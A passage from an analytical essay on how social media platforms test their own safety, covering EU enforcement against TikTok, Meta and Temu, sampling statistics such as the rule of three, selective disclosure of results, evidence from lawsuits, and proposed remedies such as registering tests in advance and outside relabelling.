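The TikTok case closely resembles Meßmer and Degeling's example. The Commission objected to how TikTok had assessed repeated recommendations of similar videos about sadness, isolation, mental health struggles or body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). It had issued other findings earlier in the year on addictive design and the protection of minors.

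TikTok had been testing ways to break up such clusters since 2021, and it had measured the same pattern in one feed when it reviewed the 16-year-old's account. It could therefore have used these methods in a risk assessment. A useful assessment would have estimated how many users received such runs of videos, how long the runs lasted, and how much the protection reduced them.

In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission says EU users saw scam advertisements billions of times. It says Meta did not properly assess how likely or severe this risk was, or examine common tactics such as AI-generated endorsements by public figures. According to the Commission, Meta had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments.

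Meta could have sampled advertising views in each country and tracked the share that went to scams. If the share stayed the same for four years, that would have been clear evidence that its safeguards were not working. Meta can now examine the Commission's file and reply. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Temu case has gone further, to a €200m fine and a remedial plan. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* concerned the shopping site's measures against illegal products, but the plan also covers its self-assessment. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu will analyse the risks specific to its own platform, use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures work, and examine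 whether its recommendations spread illegal goods. Temu has four months from the plan's acceptance to produce an interim assessment.

The Commission has also fined AliExpress €550 million in connection with illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. It was then still investigating X's handling of systemic risks, two years after opening proceedings.

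These cases put some pressure on companies to produce better evidence, but enforcement has been slow compared with how quickly feeds change. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and issued the findings on scam advertisements more than two and a half years later. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* examined the coverage of elections and public debate in companies' November 2025 risk reports and found no substantive development since the first round.

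### Narrower rules in Britain and China

Ofcom's codes on illegal content, which were issued under Britain's Online Safety Act and took effect in March 2025, include a rule on experiments with ranking systems. It applies to services that already test ranking changes on live users and have a medium or high risk of at least two listed kinds of illegal content. When they run such a test, they should also collect safety metrics that help show whether the change would expose users to more illegal content.

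A service can depart from the codes if it meets its legal duties in another way. The rule adds little work for a company that already runs A/B tests but does not require anyone to start running them. It covers illegal content, so a service could follow it without measuring whether a change sends teenagers more dieting videos.

Because illegal content is rare, the service should also record the smallest increase its test could reliably have found.

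China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require operators to review their systems regularly. Operators whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also register their algorithms with the authorities and submit a self-assessment report. The public register contains only basic information, so outsiders cannot check the tests behind these reports. The rules also require operators to promote "mainstream values", so an operator could comply partly by favouring content the authorities approve of.

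## What a passed self-test can prove

The value of a passed self-test depends first on how the testers chose what to check.

### A clean random sample

Suppose reviewers check 3,000 randomly drawn views and find no violations. If the true prevalence is p, each view has a 1 − p chance of being clean, so:

chance of a clean sample = (1 − p)^(sample size)

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the chance of a clean sample of 3,000 is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A clean sample would be even less likely at any higher prevalence, so the reviewers can be 95% confident that prevalence is below about 0.1%. After a clean sample, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

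On a platform with a billion views a day, 0.1% is still a million violating views. To lower the limit to 10,000 a day, reviewers would need a sample of 300,000 views with no violations. Even if the true rate were half that limit, they would have only a 22% chance of getting such a sample.

The limit also assumes that reviewers recognise every violation. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The views must also be sampled independently. Suppose all the violating views go to 1% of users and make up a tenth of what those users see. Reviewers who draw 3,000 views from across the whole platform have a 5% chance of finding no violations. If they take 30 views from each of 100 random users instead, the chance rises to about 38%, because the 100 users may not include anyone affected.

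### Cases the tester chose

If the testers picked the 3,000 cases themselves, a passed test sets no limit on the share of violating views. The formula works because, in a random draw, the chance of picking a violating view depends on the share of such views on the platform. Suppose all of a platform's violating views are of posts in languages the testers can't read, and the testers pick 3,000 English posts. They will find no violations whether the platform has one million violating views a day or ten million.

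Hand-picked cases are better than random samples for finding faults. Testers can also draw at random from a list they build, such as 100,000 machine-made variants of banned posts. If the system catches every variant drawn, testers can set an upper limit on the share of the list it would miss, but not on the share it would miss of variants outside the list.

Testers often choose easy attacks. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, examined six exercises in which people or software attacked language models. Testers recruited from the public worked under time limits and tended to concentrate on risks where attacks succeeded quickly, so they may not have tested harder ones at all. An operator that paid outsiders for each post they got past its moderation system could expect hundreds of misspelt slurs and very few attempts with live video. It could reduce this problem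 by setting a minimum number of hours for each kind of attack.

### Attackers who respond

A random sample describes the period in which the reviewers drew it, but spammers and scammers change their methods once the old ones stop working.

Suppose testers try 3,000 randomly chosen disguises for a banned image, and the classifier catches them all. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of disguises could still work. At that rate, an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts of the same kind has a 95% chance of getting at least one image through. The attacker can then reuse or share the disguise that worked, so nearly every later attempt may succeed until the operator notices.

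Attackers also learn from their failures, because they can see whether a post stays up. To imitate this, an operator could let its red team post repeatedly, with only the feedback an ordinary user gets, and record how long the team takes to succeed for the first time. If the team needed 2 hours before a repair and 40 hours afterwards, the repair probably made attacks harder, though a more patient or better-informed attacker might still succeed within a few hours.

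### Harms with no label

Reviewers can count only videos that fall into the categories in their instructions. If the instructions don't mention long runs of dieting videos, reviewers will mark each video as permitted, and increasing the sample from 3,000 views to 3 million won't reveal the problem.

Automated testing has the same gap. Feffer and colleagues describe exercises in which one language model attacked another and a classifier labeled which attacks had succeeded. The classifier had been trained on existing datasets, which covered only certain kinds of offensive text.

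A harm can also be missed when one team relies on another to catch it. Ruofan Ding, who worked on TikTok's recommendation engine from 2020 to 2024, told the BBC that the engineers paid little attention to what posts contained and relied on safety teams to remove harmful ones. In the interview, which MyJoyOnline republished, he compared the two groups to the teams that build a car's engine and its brakes. He said he began to see more borderline posts as TikTok kept adjusting its algorithm, and that some appeared only after a user had been browsing for a while.

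During this period, the engineers could have passed their own test by showing that people watched more, and the safety staff could have passed theirs by showing that few videos broke the rules. Neither result would reveal harmful videos that the rules allowed and that built up late in a session.

To look for harms they haven't named, operators can let reviewers mark a permitted post as troubling and explain why, ask users open questions, and read complaints that fit no category. These methods can supply categories for the next test, though they don't produce a pass or a rate.

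### When the measure becomes the target

A measure tends to become less informative once people are rewarded for improving it, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Part of the problem is chance. Suppose engineers try 20 versions of a filter, none of which changes the true prevalence of 0.1%, and estimate the prevalence under each version from 400,000 views. The lowest estimate will typically be about 0.091%. If the engineers launch that version and report its estimate, they will claim a 9% improvement that doesn't exist. A fresh sample after the launch would correct the mistake.

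Staff also focus on what the metric counts. A manager rewarded for lowering prevalence might improve detection, but might also narrow a rule so that less content violates it. Because prevalence counts every violating view equally, the manager might also neglect rare, severe harms in favour of common, mild ones.

Some decisions about what to show users don't affect a platform's published prevalence at all. A former Meta engineer told the BBC that a senior executive had decided to stop limiting borderline posts that users engaged with, because the company was losing ground to TikTok. The engineer recalled that managers had attributed the decision to the company's falling share price. If this account is right, Meta could have shown people many more of these posts without raising its published prevalence, because the posts broke no rule. Meta denied deliberately amplifying harmful content for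 financial gain.

### Results that outsiders never see

Even if every published number is accurate, an operator can mislead outsiders through its choice of question, pass mark and results to publish. If 0.1% of views are of violating content, a sample of 3,000 views has only a 5% chance of containing none. If staff draw a new sample every week, they have a 64% chance of getting at least one such clean sample within 20 weeks. Readers who see only that sample will think the platform is safer than it is.

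Red-teaming results are often incomplete too. Feffer and colleagues studied six exercises, and the organisers of only three published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they had found.

Court records and former employees' accounts give some idea of what operators leave out, and why.

Newly unredacted documents from the federal litigation over teenagers' use of social media, made public in October 2026, indicate that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study the effects on teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. In *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, O'Connor (2026) writes that Meta's researchers were frustrated because company lawyers were stopping such studies. The researchers asked whether the lawyers would approve a study of only social support and positive outcomes.

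O'Connor, a critic of the industry's influence on research, infers that the lawyers feared what the studies might find. They could also have had legitimate concerns about consent and privacy, since the studies involved young people. Those concerns would apply equally to a survey with only positive questions, so the lawyers' response to such a survey would be good evidence of their motive, but O'Connor reports no such response.

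The documents also describe plans to influence an assessment of social media by the US National Academies of Sciences. If that failed, Meta would work with another group and "ensure product feature evaluations are excluded". Such an assessment might conclude that social media in general has little effect on teenagers without testing whether a particular Instagram feature harms them.

Minutes from March 2023 show Meta staff discussing how to get academics to disavow Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who links social media to teenagers' mental illness. It is unclear whether Meta acted on those ideas, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Discussed 'Whisper Strategy' to Discredit Social Media Critic Jonathan Haidt* (2026). Meta had denied the states' allegations when it settled their part of the litigation that August.

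Whistleblowers at a US Senate hearing in 2025 alleged that Meta had deleted, doctored and blocked internal research showing that children encountered grooming, sexual harassment and violence, according to *Google's Slap on the Wrist, New Meta Whistleblowers Make Waves*, a campaign newsletter from The Tech Oversight Project.

Of the three alleged practices, doctoring a study would be the worst for an auditor, because the company's records would then contain a false figure. A blocked study leaves no result, and a deleted one leaves a gap that the auditor might notice. Meta rejected the allegations and said that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. To judge whether it had suppressed research, outsiders would also need to know how many studies staff had proposed and what happened to the results.

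**What counts as serious.** According to *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report on court records, TikTok employees warned that minors were appearing in sexual content that viewers could pay to see, and that TikTok took a share of the money. They also warned that under-18s were using loopholes to reach age-restricted content and stop parents from reviewing their activity. One executive wrote of "fighting about fixing this for months" with people who did not consider the harms severe enough.

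The executive and their colleagues disagreed about the pass mark, meaning how much harm justified a repair, so better detection would not have resolved the dispute.

Utah's lawsuit makes a similar allegation about TikTok's live-streaming feature. According to the complaint published by the Utah Attorney General (2025), experts convened by TikTok warned soon after the launch that people could misuse the feature in "harmful ways". Gizmodo reports that a later internal review found that 112,000 underage users had hosted livestreams in a single month of 2022. If these accounts are accurate, TikTok had been warned about misuse and had later measured how many underage users were hosting livestreams. TikTok has dismissed similar material from Kentucky's lawsuit as cherry-picked and outdated.

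In 2025, a member of TikTok's trust and safety staff showed the BBC internal dashboards on which a case about a politician mocked by being compared to a chicken ranked above a 16-year-old's complaint about sexualised images purporting to show her. The employee believed that TikTok wanted to protect its relationships with governments. TikTok called the whistleblowers' claims "fabricated" and said that dedicated teams handle child safety cases in parallel.

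Both accounts of the ranking could be true. One team's dashboard can show the order that team was told to work in, but another team might already have dealt with the girl's complaint. TikTok could settle the matter by publishing how long it takes to resolve complaints from children and from politicians across all its teams.

### How plaintiffs select

Evidence from lawsuits is skewed toward tests that went badly, because plaintiffs' lawyers search the files for them, whereas operators prefer to publish tests that went well. For example, the brief in which school districts accuse Meta of hiding known harms reportedly quotes Brian Boland, a former vice president, saying of user safety, "I really think they don't care" (KOAA). Boland left in 2020, so he can't say from experience what Meta did afterwards.

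Documents chosen by lawyers are no more a random sample than posts chosen by testers. One authentic document can prove that staff knew about a problem on a certain date, but not how often staff found problems or what share of them the company repaired. A complaint against Meta might look much the same whether the company had repaired 95 of 100 problems that its researchers found or only five, because five unrepaired problems could fill a long complaint.

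### Do lawsuits discourage research?

These documents exist because companies looked for problems, and some people worry that using them in court will lead companies to stop looking. A study that finds harm gives the company a chance to repair it, but also creates a record that a plaintiff can use to prove what the company knew. If the company expects the record to cost more than the repair is worth, it has a reason not to run the study.

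The record can matter in court. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Norring (2026) credited court-ordered disclosure with finally bringing out the truth about the companies. According to EPIC, a privacy campaign group, the states' claims against Meta relied heavily on the company's own research and communications. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge left the question of what Meta knew about users under 13 for trial. A company that had never tried to count such users could more easily claim ignorance.

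The outcomes of this year's trials give companies a mixed lesson:

| Case against Meta | Part played by internal records | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, child safety | The court quoted internal studies and messages in its findings | Judgments totalling $942 million, and required safeguards |
| States' federal case in Oakland | The states accused Meta of covering up research on addiction | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion during the trial, with no admission of wrongdoing |
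| New Mexico, Facebook's statements about privacy and moderation | The main dispute was over public statements about user data | Jury found over 43 million violations; judge ordered $25 billion |

*Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction* (Kerr, 2026) reports the states' accusation about research. Former Facebook safety leader Arturo Béjar testified to jurors that the company put user numbers ahead of child safety (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*), while Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, defended its record (PBS). Because Meta settled, the jury never decided how much weight the research deserved. About $5 billion of the settlement depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable obligations (Bansal and Hendrix).

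The largest award, which had the least to do with internal safety research, came from a case about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data from about 87 million Facebook profiles. Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports that the jury found that Meta had deceived users about both privacy and content moderation.

Reports differ on how the jury ruled on the state's claims about moderation. Schuettler (2026) reported in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* that the state had failed to prove that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* lists hate speech and misinformation among the subjects of 26 wilful lies. The jury may have accepted some of the state's claims about moderation and rejected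 others.

In its defence, Facebook said that it removes 99% of content that violates its standards. If this was its proactive rate, the figure does not show how much Facebook missed.

There is some evidence that companies respond to lawsuits by being more careful about what they record. According to O'Connor, Meta included lawyers in risky correspondence so it could claim attorney-client privilege, but the judge rejected the claim for these documents. The judge had already raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege when approving the states' settlement (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). O'Connor also believes that companies have written down fewer explicit plans to interfere with science since such documents got tobacco and fossil fuel companies into trouble.

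Individual employees may become more cautious too. TikTok's review of the dead teenager's account criticised the company's experiment and recommended a much smaller control group. Two senators then asked TikTok to name every employee who had been told about the experiment, according to Fortune (2026). That list could include people who had objected.

But research has continued. Meta studied teenagers' body image in the 2023–24 school year, two years after Frances Haugen's leak, and has published its moderation precision since 2025. Outside pressure can also prompt companies to investigate. TikTok reviewed its live-streaming feature and the teenager's account after inquiries from journalists. WCBM's *Landmark teen social media addiction trial unfolds as filings go public* reports that after a Telegraph reporter contacted the company in 2020, Instagram employees discussed how harmful content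 was surfacing in searches.

The examples on either side can't show the overall effect. O'Connor does not date the researchers' complaints about Meta's lawyers, so the obstruction may have begun before the lawsuits. Companies could settle the question by disclosing how many studies of harm their staff proposed, started and finished each year since 2018. If the number started fell sharply after the 2021 leak while the number proposed did not, the worry would be well founded.

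Refusing to test can also harm a company. Meta's rejected studies have become evidence against it, and the European Commission objects when a platform fails to assess a serious risk. Lawmakers could give companies more reason to test by reducing penalties for those that promptly report a failed test and fix the fault by a deadline. The reduction should not apply to compensation for people already harmed, and a company that leaves the fault in place should lose it.

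### What each remedy would repair

Registering tests in advance would make it harder to move the pass mark or hide repeated attempts. Before drawing a sample, the operator would file its question, sample size, labelling rules and pass mark with a regulator or auditor. The register could also include details drawn from Feffer and colleagues' red-teaming checklist, such as the exact version tested, the acceptable level of risk and who will receive the report. In the earlier example, the register would show all 20 weekly samples instead of just the clean one.

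The entries could stay confidential until the test ended, so attackers would not learn what the operator planned to check. Urgent investigations would need an exemption, because engineers tracing a sudden fault can't write down every question beforehand. Registration would not stop an operator from choosing only easy tests.

Separate reporting lines would address a conflict that Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, described to the BBC. Motyl said safety staff could not introduce a protection until the teams running Reels, Instagram's short-video feature, agreed to it. Those teams had a reason to refuse, because toxic posts drew more engagement. In internal research that Motyl shared, bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent in comments on Reels than on the main Instagram feed. Meta denied the whistleblowers' claims and said it had invested significantly in safety.

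If safety staff reported to a committee of the board, a product manager alone could no longer block a protection. The committee would also need to control a budget. Another former Meta employee said the company put 700 staff into expanding Reels while refusing safety teams two child-protection specialists and ten elections staff. Even an independent committee would still answer to the company's shareholders, and outsiders would learn nothing new unless it published its decisions.

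**Outside relabelling** would check whether the operator's reviewers apply the rules correctly. Suppose the reviewers label 400,000 random views and find 400 violations, a prevalence of 0.1%. Outsiders could easily recheck all 400, but they would also need to look for violations among the views marked as clean. If they rechecked 3,000 of these at random and found none, the reviewers could still have missed violations in up to 0.1% of views, so the true prevalence could be as high as 0.2%. If they rechecked 30,000 and found none, the true prevalence could be no higher than about 0.11%.

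The outsiders should sample the views themselves, since an operator could otherwise send them the easy ones. They should also be free to add categories, or they will repeat the operator's omissions. To protect users' privacy, they could do the work on the operator's computers.

Meta's settlement with the states provides for an independent auditor with access to staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The auditor's job is to check whether Meta carries out the settlement, so it may never examine harms that the settlement leaves out.

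Requiring companies to publish their test results would reduce selective disclosure. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, pointed out that the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the data. A company could promptly disclose that it had run a test and whether the system passed, but delay publishing details that would help attackers.

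The duty to publish should apply from the start of a study. If companies only had to publish finished studies, they could avoid embarrassment by cancelling any that were going badly. Publication would also increase the legal risk of looking for problems, so the duty would work best alongside rules that penalise companies for failing to look.

Independent research could take the choice of questions away from the operator. Under the settlement, a new foundation will study teenagers' well-being online, according to Scientific American. If the foundation is truly independent, Meta's lawyers could not veto its questions as they allegedly vetoed those of Meta's own staff. But without access to logs and A/B tests, it would face the same limits as other outsiders.

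Protection for internal researchers matters most when the other safeguards fail. The TikTok employee and the former Meta engineer spoke to the BBC under invented names, which makes their accounts harder to check. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, sued Meta in June 2026, alleging that it had used an arbitrator to stop her from disclosing misconduct (Law360's *Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order*).

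A law could let employees take test results to a regulator despite any confidentiality agreement, and forbid the company to punish them for it. The regulator could then demand the full study and any later tests that reached a different result. This would protect users' data better than a public leak, and would let the company supply the context it often says is missing.
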